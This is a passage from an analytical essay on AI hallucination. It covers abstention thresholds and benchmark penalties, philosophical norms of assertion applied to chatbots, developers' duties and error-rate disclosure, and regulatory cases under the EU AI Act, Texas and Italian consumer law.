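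GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions by default, but only 1.5% when the instructions encouraged guessing. Its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points, to 21.8%, and its wrong answers by about 56, to 76.7%, which is almost ten more wrong answers for each extra right one. Its default caution is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. With the same instructions, o4-mini got 20.2% right, so its higher accuracy by default came from guessing more often.

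The check works much less well for high-stakes questions, because a model that makes the same mistake twice will pass it. At L = 3, GPT-5's remaining errors would cancel out the value of its right answers. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would do worse than if they declined every question, and only Gemini 3 Pro would do clearly better.

### Newer models

The main score on Artificial Analysis's Omniscience test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets L to 1. Only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 would have done at least as well by declining every question, which scores zero.

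The best models now do far better. In version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon the top score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Based on the published rates, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined the rest or answered them only in part. Fable answered 68% correctly and 22% incorrectly. The next table shows how the two would compare if their answers stayed the same and only the penalty changed.

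| Penalty L | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 | 0 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 | about 45 | about 2 | 0 |
| 9 | about 18 | about −130 | 0 |

Fable gives more correct answers and is the better model if errors carry no penalty. Carbon becomes better once the penalty for an error exceeds about half the credit for a correct answer. Either model might decline more often if its instructions stated a high penalty, so the lower rows are not predictions of how it would behave.

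A model can also become more cautious while losing very few correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, and it lost so few correct ones that the change would be worthwhile even if the penalty for a wrong answer were only a fifteenth of the credit for a correct one.

Greater size alone does not seem to produce this caution. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters were about equally good at abstaining. Performance varied greatly by subject. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but on a set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for Carbon or Fable. A finding more likely to remain useful is that standing instructions describing when to abstain made both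 ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without making them decline many more questions that they should have answered.

### Whether developers owe this to users

When a model declines to answer, it avoids some false answers but also withholds some correct ones. The dispute is over whether a developer must accept this loss of helpfulness to protect users from false answers.

One argument for requiring a model to decline when it would otherwise guess is that a false answer does a different kind of harm from no answer. A person given a false answer may act on it, often with no way to tell that it is false, whereas "I don't know" usually leaves them no worse off and aware that they need to look elsewhere. The developer is also better placed to detect a guess, because it can run the model twice and compare the answers, while the user normally sees only one confident reply.

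This precaution costs little, at least on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on the whole experiment, or less than two cents per answer, including the comparisons.

OpenAI's guidance for its models also supports some abstention. As Kalai and colleagues note, it ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking makes L, and therefore the threshold, greater than 0, so the models should sometimes decline questions that they have a small chance of getting right. How often they should decline depends on how much worse an error is than no answer, which the ranking does not specify. OpenAI could justify leaving the consistency check out of GPT-5 if L were 0.1, but not if it were 0.5.

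These arguments support a duty to decline when an answer's expected harm clearly exceeds its expected benefit, but not a duty to eliminate every error, which could require a model to withhold many useful answers to prevent a few trivial mistakes.

### Would users leave?

A company may reply that people will not use an assistant that keeps saying "I don't know" when a competitor always has an answer. Storchan claims in the title of an article that ChatGPT's business model depends on hallucinations. The cautious company could also lose customers without leaving anyone better informed. If users take its declined questions to a chatbot that always guesses, most of the false answers will still reach them.

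There is little direct evidence on this. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 admits ignorance less often than its peers. Yet when people compared models' responses blind, GPT-5.5 ranked only seventh for text in April 2026, and Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. Being willing to guess was evidently not enough to win people over. But voters also care about style, speed and skill at other tasks, so these rankings don't show how people would respond if a single model became more cautious.

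The developer's duty would not disappear just because some users left. A pharmacy must still ask for prescriptions even if it loses customers by doing so. The comparison is imperfect, since a guess is sometimes right and may be all a user wants. Losing users counts against the duty mainly to the extent that those users end up worse off.

Competition is a good reason to change the tests that all developers care about. Kalai and colleagues want the field's main tests to use open rubrics, because high scores on a separate hallucination test may not make up for lower scores on the tests that developers advertise. Artificial Analysis moved partway in this direction by adding Omniscience to its general ranking of models in version 4.0, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

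According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the current version gives 10% of the total weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. An extra answer can raise the accuracy score, but a wrong one lowers the hallucination score. With these weights, a model with Carbon's results would gain from answering another question only if it had at least about a 58% chance of being right. So at least one prominent ranking now gives developers a reason to discourage guesses, although most of its weight still comes from tests of other work, such as coding.

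### Who would receive the refusals?

Models tend to be least reliable about facts that appear rarely in their training data. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about large cities and 40% of questions about villages, and cannot distinguish its correct answers about villages from its wrong ones. With a confidence threshold of 75%, it will answer every question about cities and none about villages. People with rare diseases, or with questions about little-known places, would therefore get more refusals than other users.

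The threshold deprives villagers of the 40% of answers that would have been right, but without it, 60% of the answers they received would be false. They get poor service in either case, but declining at least lets them know it. If a right answer about a village is very valuable and a wrong one does little harm, the rule would set a lower threshold and let the model guess.

A model that recognises its ignorance can do better than simply refuse, by searching the web or a database before it replies. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with limited knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit this work because they can send the questions they cannot answer to external tools. Search takes time and money, and the legal research tools that searched a library still gave false answers. Search also cannot supply facts that nobody has published. Still, it could help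 the villagers much more than a refusal or a guess.

### One threshold for everyone

The building manager needs a threshold of about 92%, but someone playing a quiz game may want a guess even if it is unlikely to be right. Any fixed threshold therefore makes the model decline too often for some people and too rarely for others. Kalai and colleagues accept that the value of a response depends on its context.

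Users could state their own threshold, for example by asking the model to answer only if it is at least 90% sure. In the experiment, raising the stated threshold made the models decline more often in all but one case. But the models were so overconfident that a user who asked for 90% certainty would have received less. A developer offering this setting would need to test whether the answers met the stated threshold.

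Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so the developer has to choose a default. The developer could set a higher one for subjects such as load limits and drug doses than for acronyms, although the model would sometimes misjudge how the user intended to use the answer.

A model can also give a partial answer instead of answering in full or declining. Suppose it is 30% sure of someone's exact date of birth but 90% sure that the date is in autumn. With an L of 3, giving the date is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points on average. If the correct season is worth half a point to the user, giving only the season is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.15 points on average. The model should therefore name the season and leave out the date, though a test that accepts only the exact date would give it no credit. Kirichenko and colleagues count such responses as abstentions.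 This is sensible for detecting overconfidence, but it means that an assistant with a high abstention rate can still be helpful.

These replies do not remove the drawbacks of declining, but they show that those drawbacks are a weak reason to leave today's models as they are. A developer could tell its model when to abstain, let it search when its confidence is low, and set a stricter default where errors are dangerous. Developers seem to owe users at least these measures when testing shows that they prevent many errors and lose few right answers. A 90% threshold for every question would be much harder to justify.

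### Testing the cost to users

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how people respond to refusals. A company could study this by randomly assigning willing users to versions of its assistant with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and following them for several months. It would record how often they came back and what they did after a refusal. For a sample of questions, it would also ask them later what they had concluded and check whether they were right.

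If people with the 75% version believed fewer falsehoods, learned nearly as many truths and mostly kept using the assistant, the objection about helpfulness would be much weaker. If they took the declined questions to a chatbot that guessed and believed its answers, refusals alone would achieve little, and the case for adding search would be stronger. The trial would need to last long enough for users to discover some of their mistakes. A false answer can be just as satisfying as a true one at first, so a short trial would favour the version that guesses most.

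## Whether a machine that cannot guarantee truth may assert

When an assistant answers, it usually does so without hedging, telling a building manager "This lift carries eight people" rather than "This lift probably carries eight people". Philosophers call this kind of statement an assertion, and many of them think a speaker needs adequate grounds to make one. If they are right, an unhedged answer could be improper even when it is true, and developers might owe users more careful wording as well as fewer errors.

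### Knowledge, truth or reasonable belief

A norm of assertion is a rule about when a speaker may assert something. The debate is about the speaker's grounds, not whether a remark is tactful or relevant. Timothy Williamson proposed the best-known norm, "One must: assert p only if one knows p" (quoted in Willard-Kyle, *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*). Williamson thinks this rule is part of what makes an utterance an assertion, just as the rule that bishops move diagonally is part of what makes a game chess.

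His evidence comes from the way people talk. "How do you know?" is a natural reply to almost any assertion, although the speaker has not claimed to know anything. It sounds absurd to say "The lift carries eight people, but I don't know that it does", although both halves could be true. Both facts make sense if people present themselves as knowing what they assert. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* adds Peter Unger's observation that a speaker who switches to "I think so" when challenged has retreated to a weaker claim.

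Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, argues that an assertion must be true but that the speaker need not know it. His main evidence is that people properly make predictions, such as "It will rain tonight", without knowing that they are true. He explains Williamson's evidence for a knowledge requirement by combining the truth norm with general rules of conversation. *Assertion, knowledge and predictions* (2012) replies that predictions are not real counterexamples to that requirement. Some philosophers treat prediction as a separate speech act with its own norm.

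*Norms of Assertion* (Lackey 2007) holds that a speaker may assert whatever it is reasonable for her to believe. Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a devout Christian teacher who cannot bring herself to believe in evolution but recognises that the evidence for it is overwhelming. Stella tells her pupils that humans evolved from earlier species. She does not know this, because she does not believe it, yet she seems to be doing her job well.

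Willard-Kyle tries to combine the strengths of Williamson's and Lackey's accounts by requiring only that the speaker be in a position to know. A hypochondriac with clear test results may be unable to believe that he is healthy, but someone with a different psychology could know it from the same evidence, so the hypochondriac may assert it. Norms of this kind are easier to apply to a machine because they depend on what the evidence supports and do not require the speaker to believe what it says.

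Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 95 right and cannot tell which five are wrong.

| Norm | The 95 true answers | The five false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Williamson) | Proper only if the grounds for them amount to knowledge | Improper |
| Truth (Weiner) | Proper | Improper |
| Reasonable belief (Lackey) | Proper if a 95% chance of being right makes belief reasonable | Proper on the same condition |

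Many defenders of the knowledge norm say that a speaker who had good reason to think she knew has an excuse for breaking the rule. Critics find this use of excuses too general. On Lackey's view, a reasonable speaker hasn't broken a rule and needs no excuse. The difference could matter to the people who received the five false answers, because someone who has committed an excusable wrong may still owe them a correction.

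Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) defend a more permissive standard in *Assertion is Weak*. They argue that people may say whatever they believe, and that belief requires only fairly low confidence. If they are right, 95% confidence is probably enough for almost any unhedged answer.

### The lottery ticket and the newspaper

Suppose the winner of a million-ticket lottery has been drawn but not announced. Your friend, who doesn't know the result, says "Your ticket didn't win". She has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, yet many people think she should have said only that the ticket had almost certainly lost.

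In *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, Greenberg reports Williamson's explanation that purely statistical evidence does not give the speaker knowledge. The truth norm alone does not explain the case, because her statement is true and she had strong evidence for it. Weiner therefore appeals to the general rules of conversation. On this kind of explanation, her flat statement would mislead you into thinking she had seen the result. Lackey's norm seems to permit the statement, so Lackey has to explain away the impression that it is improper.

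Now suppose your friend has read the winning number in a newspaper that misprints one such number in 10,000. She may tell you flatly what the number was, although she is a hundred times more likely to be wrong than when she reasoned from the odds that your ticket had lost. So whether she may assert something must depend on more than how likely she is to be right. The newspaper normally prints a number because it was drawn, but your friend would have reasoned the same way about the odds if your ticket had won.

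Two imaginary models show how this applies to machines. The first has a record of every lift's capacity, copied from the manufacturer's plates, with errors in 5% of the entries. The second has no records, but it has learned that 95% of lifts in office buildings carry eight people, so it always answers "eight". Each is right 95% of the time, and neither can identify which of its answers are wrong.

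The first model is like the newspaper. Its true answers might count as knowledge, although a newspaper that misprinted one number in 20 might not give its readers knowledge. The second is like the friend who reasons from the odds, and under the knowledge norm none of its flat answers is proper, even the true ones. A practical objection is that it gives the wrong capacity for every unusual lift, so everyone with a six-person lift gets the answer eight.

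Real models seem to do some of each. A model that gives the chemical symbol for gold is repeating what many reliable documents state, as a well-read person would. If it says that a particular village library closes on Sundays only because most village libraries do, it is reasoning from the odds. Looking up the library's hours first would make the answer more like ordinary testimony. A guess at a stranger's birthday is much worse than the lottery claim because it is nearly always false. The user usually sees the same kind of confident sentence in every case, and cannot tell from an overall accuracy of 95% how many answers were based on the odds.

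### Whether models assert anything

All this assumes that a model can make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024) give several reasons to take the idea seriously in *Chatting with Bots*. Informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also produce fiction, questions and warnings, and people treat a false sentence in a requested story differently from a false sentence in an answer. When someone challenges an answer, a chatbot can often defend, explain or withdraw it.

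One prominent objection is that chatbots produce bullshit. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made this charge in a 2024 paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, and a Language Log post of the same name quotes the definition behind it. According to Harry Frankfurt, a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs. A bullshitter wants to seem to be telling the truth but does not care whether he is, so he misrepresents what he is up to. The three philosophers argue that a program cannot care about truth and that its designers built it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They count indifference to truth as "soft" bullshit so that they do not have to prove the program intends to deceive.

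The charge of bullshit is fair to a base model, whose training rewards likely text, but less fair to an assistant whose developer has trained it to be accurate. The assistant may still care about nothing, but its output no longer depends only on what sounds plausible. *Chatbot Apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a widespread concern about outputs that look like assertions but "have no connection to the truth". Taken literally, that cannot be correct of a model that is right 95% of the time. But true output does not refute the charge, since Frankfurt allows that bullshit can be true.

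Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that training for accuracy can give a model's output the function of describing the world. But they think that to assert something, a speaker must also be open to sanctions. On Williams and Bayne's account, this means that listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings could recalibrate itself after enough complaints. It would respond to criticism, but a bad reputation would do it no harm. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are different, because they doubt that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

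Other objections concern whether a model has the mental states that assertion requires. Bernard Williams thought that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes, and it is unclear whether a model decides or believes anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further, arguing that a model's sentences have no literal meaning because it cannot have the necessary intentions.

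One might reply that none of this matters to the listener, since passengers learn their gate number from an airport loudspeaker whether a person or a computer makes the announcement. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, answers that the resemblance is superficial. In the central cases of assertion, a speaker gives her word out of a kind of respect for what her listener is trying to find out, and the listener owes her the same respect in return. We owe nothing of the kind to present-day models, so he concludes that they lack this respect and cannot assert, though they may transmit knowledge as a reliable clock does.

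The disagreement is partly about what the word "assertion" should cover. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests abstracting from the human features of assertion until the concept fits machines. Williams and Bayne doubt this will succeed and prefer an intermediate category. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting, though she may not fully understand her words or the rules for using them. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too. Chatbots' strengths and weaknesses differ from a toddler's; for instance, they grasp many concepts better.

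This describes the evidence sensibly, but it does not make anyone answerable for a false load limit. People would blame an engineer for a false statement in a way they would not blame a toddler.

### Whether the norm binds the developer

If a model cannot be at fault, perhaps its developer is the real speaker. Philip Nickel proposed something like this in 2013, using the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request, even though his daughter says the words. Nickel similarly traces responsibility for a machine's speech to people or companies, or in some cases to nobody.

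If the developer asserted every answer, it would break the knowledge and truth norms each time its assistant stated a falsehood. But the father knew what his daughter would ask for, whereas nobody at the company has seen the answer about the lift. Williams and Bayne think the proxy view works best where an organisation has endorsed the output in advance, as when a police department uses a system to issue its traffic fines. They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If the chatbot only relays a message, the proxy view doesn't account for how much of the wording and content the chatbot supplies. If it speaks more freely, as a spokesperson does, it makes its own claims about what the company believes, and the original objections to machine assertion apply again.

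Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, concludes that sometimes nobody can answer for what a chatbot tells us. He imagines a future home assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If it wrongly reports that the sun is shining, he thinks resenting Amazon, which sold the device with a warning that it would need time to learn, would be out of place. In his view, we must either extend the idea of responsibility to such chatbots or accept that we do not know how to describe what they do.

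Löhr's example depends on a device that changes after its sale and on an error that does little harm. He accepts that the company would be responsible for a defective product if the errors continued after the learning period. An assistant that gives everyone the same wrong load limit is closer to a defective product of this kind. Its developer could not have predicted this particular answer but could have known from tests that about 5% of the answers would be false.

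The developer's duty does not depend on whether anyone asserts the assistant's sentences. A clock asserts nothing, but a clockmaker who knows that one in 20 of his clocks runs an hour slow should not sell them as if they all kept good time. Greenberg denies that assertion has its own norm. He explains improper assertions by a rule for all actions, that people should not act on beliefs they hold on poor grounds. Releasing an assistant that answers questions about load limits is an action, so a developer that merely assumes the answers are good enough breaks this rule whether or not the assistant asserts anything.

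Peter Pagin takes another approach, based on the moral rule against misleading people. Someone who asserts what she does not know misleads her listener by presenting herself as knowing it. Greenberg rejects this as a theory of assertion because the fault in the lottery case seems to lie in the speaker's evidence, not her morals. But the moral fault is the relevant one for a developer. If it trains a model to phrase guesses like well-supported answers, it can expect users to confuse the two.

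### Negligent falsehoods and a legal duty of truth

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a contemporary system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A judge can apply this standard without establishing what the system believed or intended, which an accusation of lying would require.

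The standard suits the duties of a fallible developer, because what counts as negligent depends on what is feasible. On this reading, the roughly 30 false answers per 100 questions that the consistency check removed from GPT-5's results on SimpleQA were negligent, since an available method could have prevented them. The false answers that remained might not be negligent, at least until someone finds a better check. The lottery claim would easily meet the standard, because a one-in-a-million risk of error is hardly unacceptable. In that respect the standard is closer to Lackey's norm than to Williamson's.

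Someone still has to decide what likelihood of error is unacceptable, and judging each statement separately could miss many small mistakes. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell are more concerned with these. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they use the term "careless speech" for confident, plausible answers that contain subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They fear that the damage to science, education and shared knowledge will build up, even if few of the errors would be worth suing over.

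They find only limited truth-telling duties in European law, mostly for particular sectors, and propose a new one for the companies that provide language models. Because the duty falls on providers, it does not require a model to be capable of assertion. It also does not demand the impossible, since providers need only reduce careless speech and bring models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. The main difficulty is probably agreeing on what is true when experts or communities are divided.

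### Hedged answers and blanket notices

A speaker who lacks the grounds to assert something outright can often make a weaker claim. Your friend does not know that your lottery ticket lost, but she knows that it almost certainly did. The model with no lift records could say "Most lifts in office buildings carry eight people, but I have no figure for this one". That answer is true whatever this lift's capacity is, and the manager who reads it knows to check the plate.

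Many companies instead display a general notice that their assistant can make mistakes. This does not have the same effect, since an author who warns of errors in her preface still asserts the date she gives on page 40. A notice could still lower the standard for the answers under it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sanford Goldberg's view that the grounds a speaker needs depend partly on what speaker and listener can reasonably take each other to expect. If user and developer both understand that an assistant is only guessing, its unhedged answers may be acceptable as guesses. Small print that few people read would not create that understanding, especially if the advertising encourages people to trust the answers.

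A hedge on a particular claim can also save the user work. Suppose a model is certain to be right on 80 of 100 questions and has a 75% chance on each of the other 20, so it gets 95 right on average. A user who sees only a general notice must check all 100 answers to be sure of finding every error. If the model adds "probably" to the 20 doubtful answers, the user needs to check only those. If it adds "probably" to 20 answers chosen at random, on average four of the five expected errors will be among the 80 answers without it.

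The hedge is therefore useful only if the model can distinguish its doubtful answers from its safe ones. A model that cannot do this at all could truthfully attach "95% likely" to every answer, but that would add little to a general notice that the model can be wrong.

Research on whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy is mixed. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues compared chatbots with people on tasks that included answering trivia questions and predicting American football results. The chatbots judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, or slightly better, and like people they tended to be overconfident. But ChatGPT and Gemini often failed to lower their confidence after doing badly. The models in the SimpleQA experiment with stated penalties were also overconfident.

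*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of the models' ordinary answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This directly supports hedging each claim separately. It also suggests that models can have useful information about their own reliability that their usual wording does not convey. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results may not describe current assistants.

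A developer can test its model's hedges by collecting the answers that contain "probably" and counting how many are right. If 75% of them are right, compared with 99% of answers without a hedge, users can learn what "probably" means. The word doesn't help users judge which answers are more reliable if both figures are 75%.

An accurate hedge is not always enough. A manager who reads that her lift "probably" carries eight people may remember only the number, or repeat it to her staff without the hedge. "Probably" is usually enough for a question about an acronym, but where a mistake could injure someone, the model should give the figure's source or withhold the figure.

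## What disclosing error rates requires

If a model can pick out its doubtful answers, the developer can hedge only those. If it cannot, the developer can still measure how often the answers are false and publish the rate. The developer might then argue that users who rely on the assistant have accepted the risk, but a single percentage can mislead them even when it is accurate.

### Why one number misleads

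Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 50 of them and gets 10 wrong. Its error rate is 10% of questions but 20% of answers. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is 17%, or 10 out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly. The table compares this model with one that answers all 100 questions and also gets 10 wrong.

| | Answers 50, gets 10 wrong | Answers 100, gets 10 wrong |
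|---|---|---|
| Wrong, share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong, share of answers | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | 17% | 100% |

Each developer can truthfully claim a lower error rate than the other. A very low rate may also reflect ignorance, since a model that knows very little can achieve one by declining nearly every question. In one edition of Artificial Analysis's results, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

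Averages also hide differences between subjects. Suppose 40 of the first model's 50 answers are about history, with two wrong, and 10 are about lifts, with eight wrong. The error rates are 5% and 80%, so a building manager who sees only the 20% average will trust the assistant's answers about lifts far too much. If other users got 40 answers about lifts and 10 about history, about 65% of their answers would be wrong, even though the model was the same.

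Long responses also complicate error rates, because each can contain many claims. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with 0.8% of claims incorrect but a major error in 5.8% of responses. The two figures would be consistent if errors were independent and a typical response made about seven claims. Journalists can easily confuse per-claim and per-response rates. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) starts from a rate of 9.6% for incorrect claims and concludes that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations. With seven claims per response and independent errors, about half of responses would contain at least one.

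Published error rates for GPT-5 range from about 1% to 81%.

| Rate | Share of what | Test | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Questions not answered correctly | Omniscience, with difficult questions and no search | Artificial Analysis |
| 49% | All questions | Omniscience | Artificial Analysis |
| 44% | All questions | SimpleQA, with short factual questions | Kalai and colleagues |
| 9.6% | Claims | OpenAI's own test at launch | OpenAI |
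| 7.3% | Responses, counting only major errors | Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, for GPT-5 Thinking | OpenAI |
| 1.1% | Claims | The same prompts, for GPT-5 Thinking | OpenAI |

All six could be correct, and a user who saw any one of them alone would learn little about the answer on her screen.

### What an adequate disclosure contains

A useful disclosure lets readers judge whether the test resembles their own use. The invented example below is for an assistant that answers questions about lifts.

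| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Giving a lift's rated capacity, with web search on |
| Population of questions | 2,000 questions, drawn at random from those that building managers asked in August 2026 |
| Abstention rate | 20%, or 400 questions |
| Error rate, with its denominator | 48 wrong answers, which is 3% of answers and 2.4% of questions |
| Severity | 12 of the 48 overstated the capacity |
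| Date of the test | September 2026 |
| Model version | The exact release, with the settings that users get by default |
| Who measured it | An outside engineering firm, which compared the answers with manufacturers' plates |

The severity line separates the 12 dangerous errors from the 36 that would only be inconvenient. Makers of medical tests similarly report missed cases and false alarms separately. The number of questions shows how precise the result is. With 1,600 answers, the true error rate probably lies between about 2% and 4%. The date and version matter because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

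Few users would read all this, and most don't need to. A building manager needs one sentence beside the answer, such as "In tests, about 3 in 100 of these figures were wrong, so check the plate." The full table is for people who buy the assistant for others, compare it with rivals or check the developer's claims.

### What developers publish

Developers report most of their test results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hallucination test that uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns that the results "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production" because these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination. The results show that Astra makes fewer errors than its predecessor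 on hard cases, but not how often it errs in ordinary use. Neither measure includes how often it declined to answer.

The card does include a dated list of changes. On 22 September 2026, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health tests and explained that it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

OpenAI was less open about changes to the blog post that announced Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Astra's hallucination rate was listed as 4.2% at first, 2% later the same afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next day. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. With the lower figures, Sol appeared to hallucinate nearly five times as often as Astra instead of about three times.

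An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Variation of that size hardly matters for a score of 98%, but it is about as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card does not give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. The drop from 4.2% to 2% would mean about two fewer errors in a test of 100 items, which could easily be chance, but 220 fewer in a test of 10,000.

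Anthropic has published more of the breakdown for at least one test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. It therefore got 27% of all the questions wrong, or about 31% of those it answered. Readers can calculate whichever rate they need from these figures. However, Anthropic wrote the test, and the model had no access to search, which many users would have.

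### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules on declaring accuracy only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires the instructions for these systems to state their level of accuracy and the metrics used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Neither article specifies a denominator, so a provider might still be able to choose between 10% and 20% in the first example. The instructions also go to the organisation that uses the system, not necessarily to the person harmed by an error.

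Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Lifts are among those products, so an AI safety component in a lift could be high-risk, but a chatbot that tells a building manager the lift's capacity ordinarily would not be. The Act's list of uses includes legal research software for judges but not for lawyers.

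Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Since August 2025 it has required providers to document how they trained and tested a model, including the test results, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. Providers must also help companies that build products on the model understand its capabilities and limitations. Some open-source models are exempt. The article does not require anyone to give chatbot users an error rate.

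### Pieces Technologies and its advertised rate

Regulators have also used ordinary consumer law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for hospital inpatients. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces advertised that the software drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Pieces also claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000.

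Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces, a healthcare generative AI company, on 18 September 2024. According to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the company's metrics were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were giving Pieces patient data in real time. The announcement does not include a corrected error rate.

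A rate that low is very hard to establish. If it refers to summaries, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors to be 95% confident in its claim, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. At exactly one in 100,000, about 54 of the 5.4 million summaries would contain a severe error, and the rate excludes errors that Pieces considered less than severe.

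Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a press statement included in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said that its rates came from an independently developed classification of risks by severity, and that the industry had no common classification for this kind of software. If so, a hospital cannot know what "severe" means unless the company explains it.

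The settlement requires such explanations, and Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) lists its terms. Pieces must disclose what any accuracy metric in its marketing means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also give customers documentation of the data or models behind the product and the product's intended purpose, known limitations and potential misuses. The agreement lasts five years. Pieces paid no penalties, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

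These terms address definitions and severity well, but they leave two gaps. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) explains that Pieces must define its metrics if it advertises with them, so it could comply by advertising no figure. The company can also choose between an explanation and an audit, but a hospital would need the explanation to judge whether the test cases resemble its own patients and the audit to trust the result.

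### DeepSeek and its warnings

In April 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough about hallucinations. DeepSeek's existing notice, below the box where users type, read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and it was in English even for people writing in Italian.

AGCM (2025) records that DeepSeek defended itself partly by arguing that no provider has fully solved hallucination and that it can only be mitigated. The company also argued that it had met its duty of care by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources, and that its notices were already sufficient.

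The authority accepted that current technology cannot eliminate hallucinations, but it did not drop the case for that reason. On 16 December 2025 it closed the investigation without finding an infringement, after making DeepSeek's proposed commitments binding. DeepSeek had 90 days to add a permanent notice in Italian that answers may contain inaccuracies and that users should always verify them. It also committed to put similar notices on the registration page and in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and to translate the full terms of use into Italian. If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the authority can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million.

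DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations through better data, further training and access to current sources. AGCM welcomed this but considered the notices alone enough to answer its complaint. Its decision sets no target for the reduction, so it would be hard to show that DeepSeek had broken this promise.

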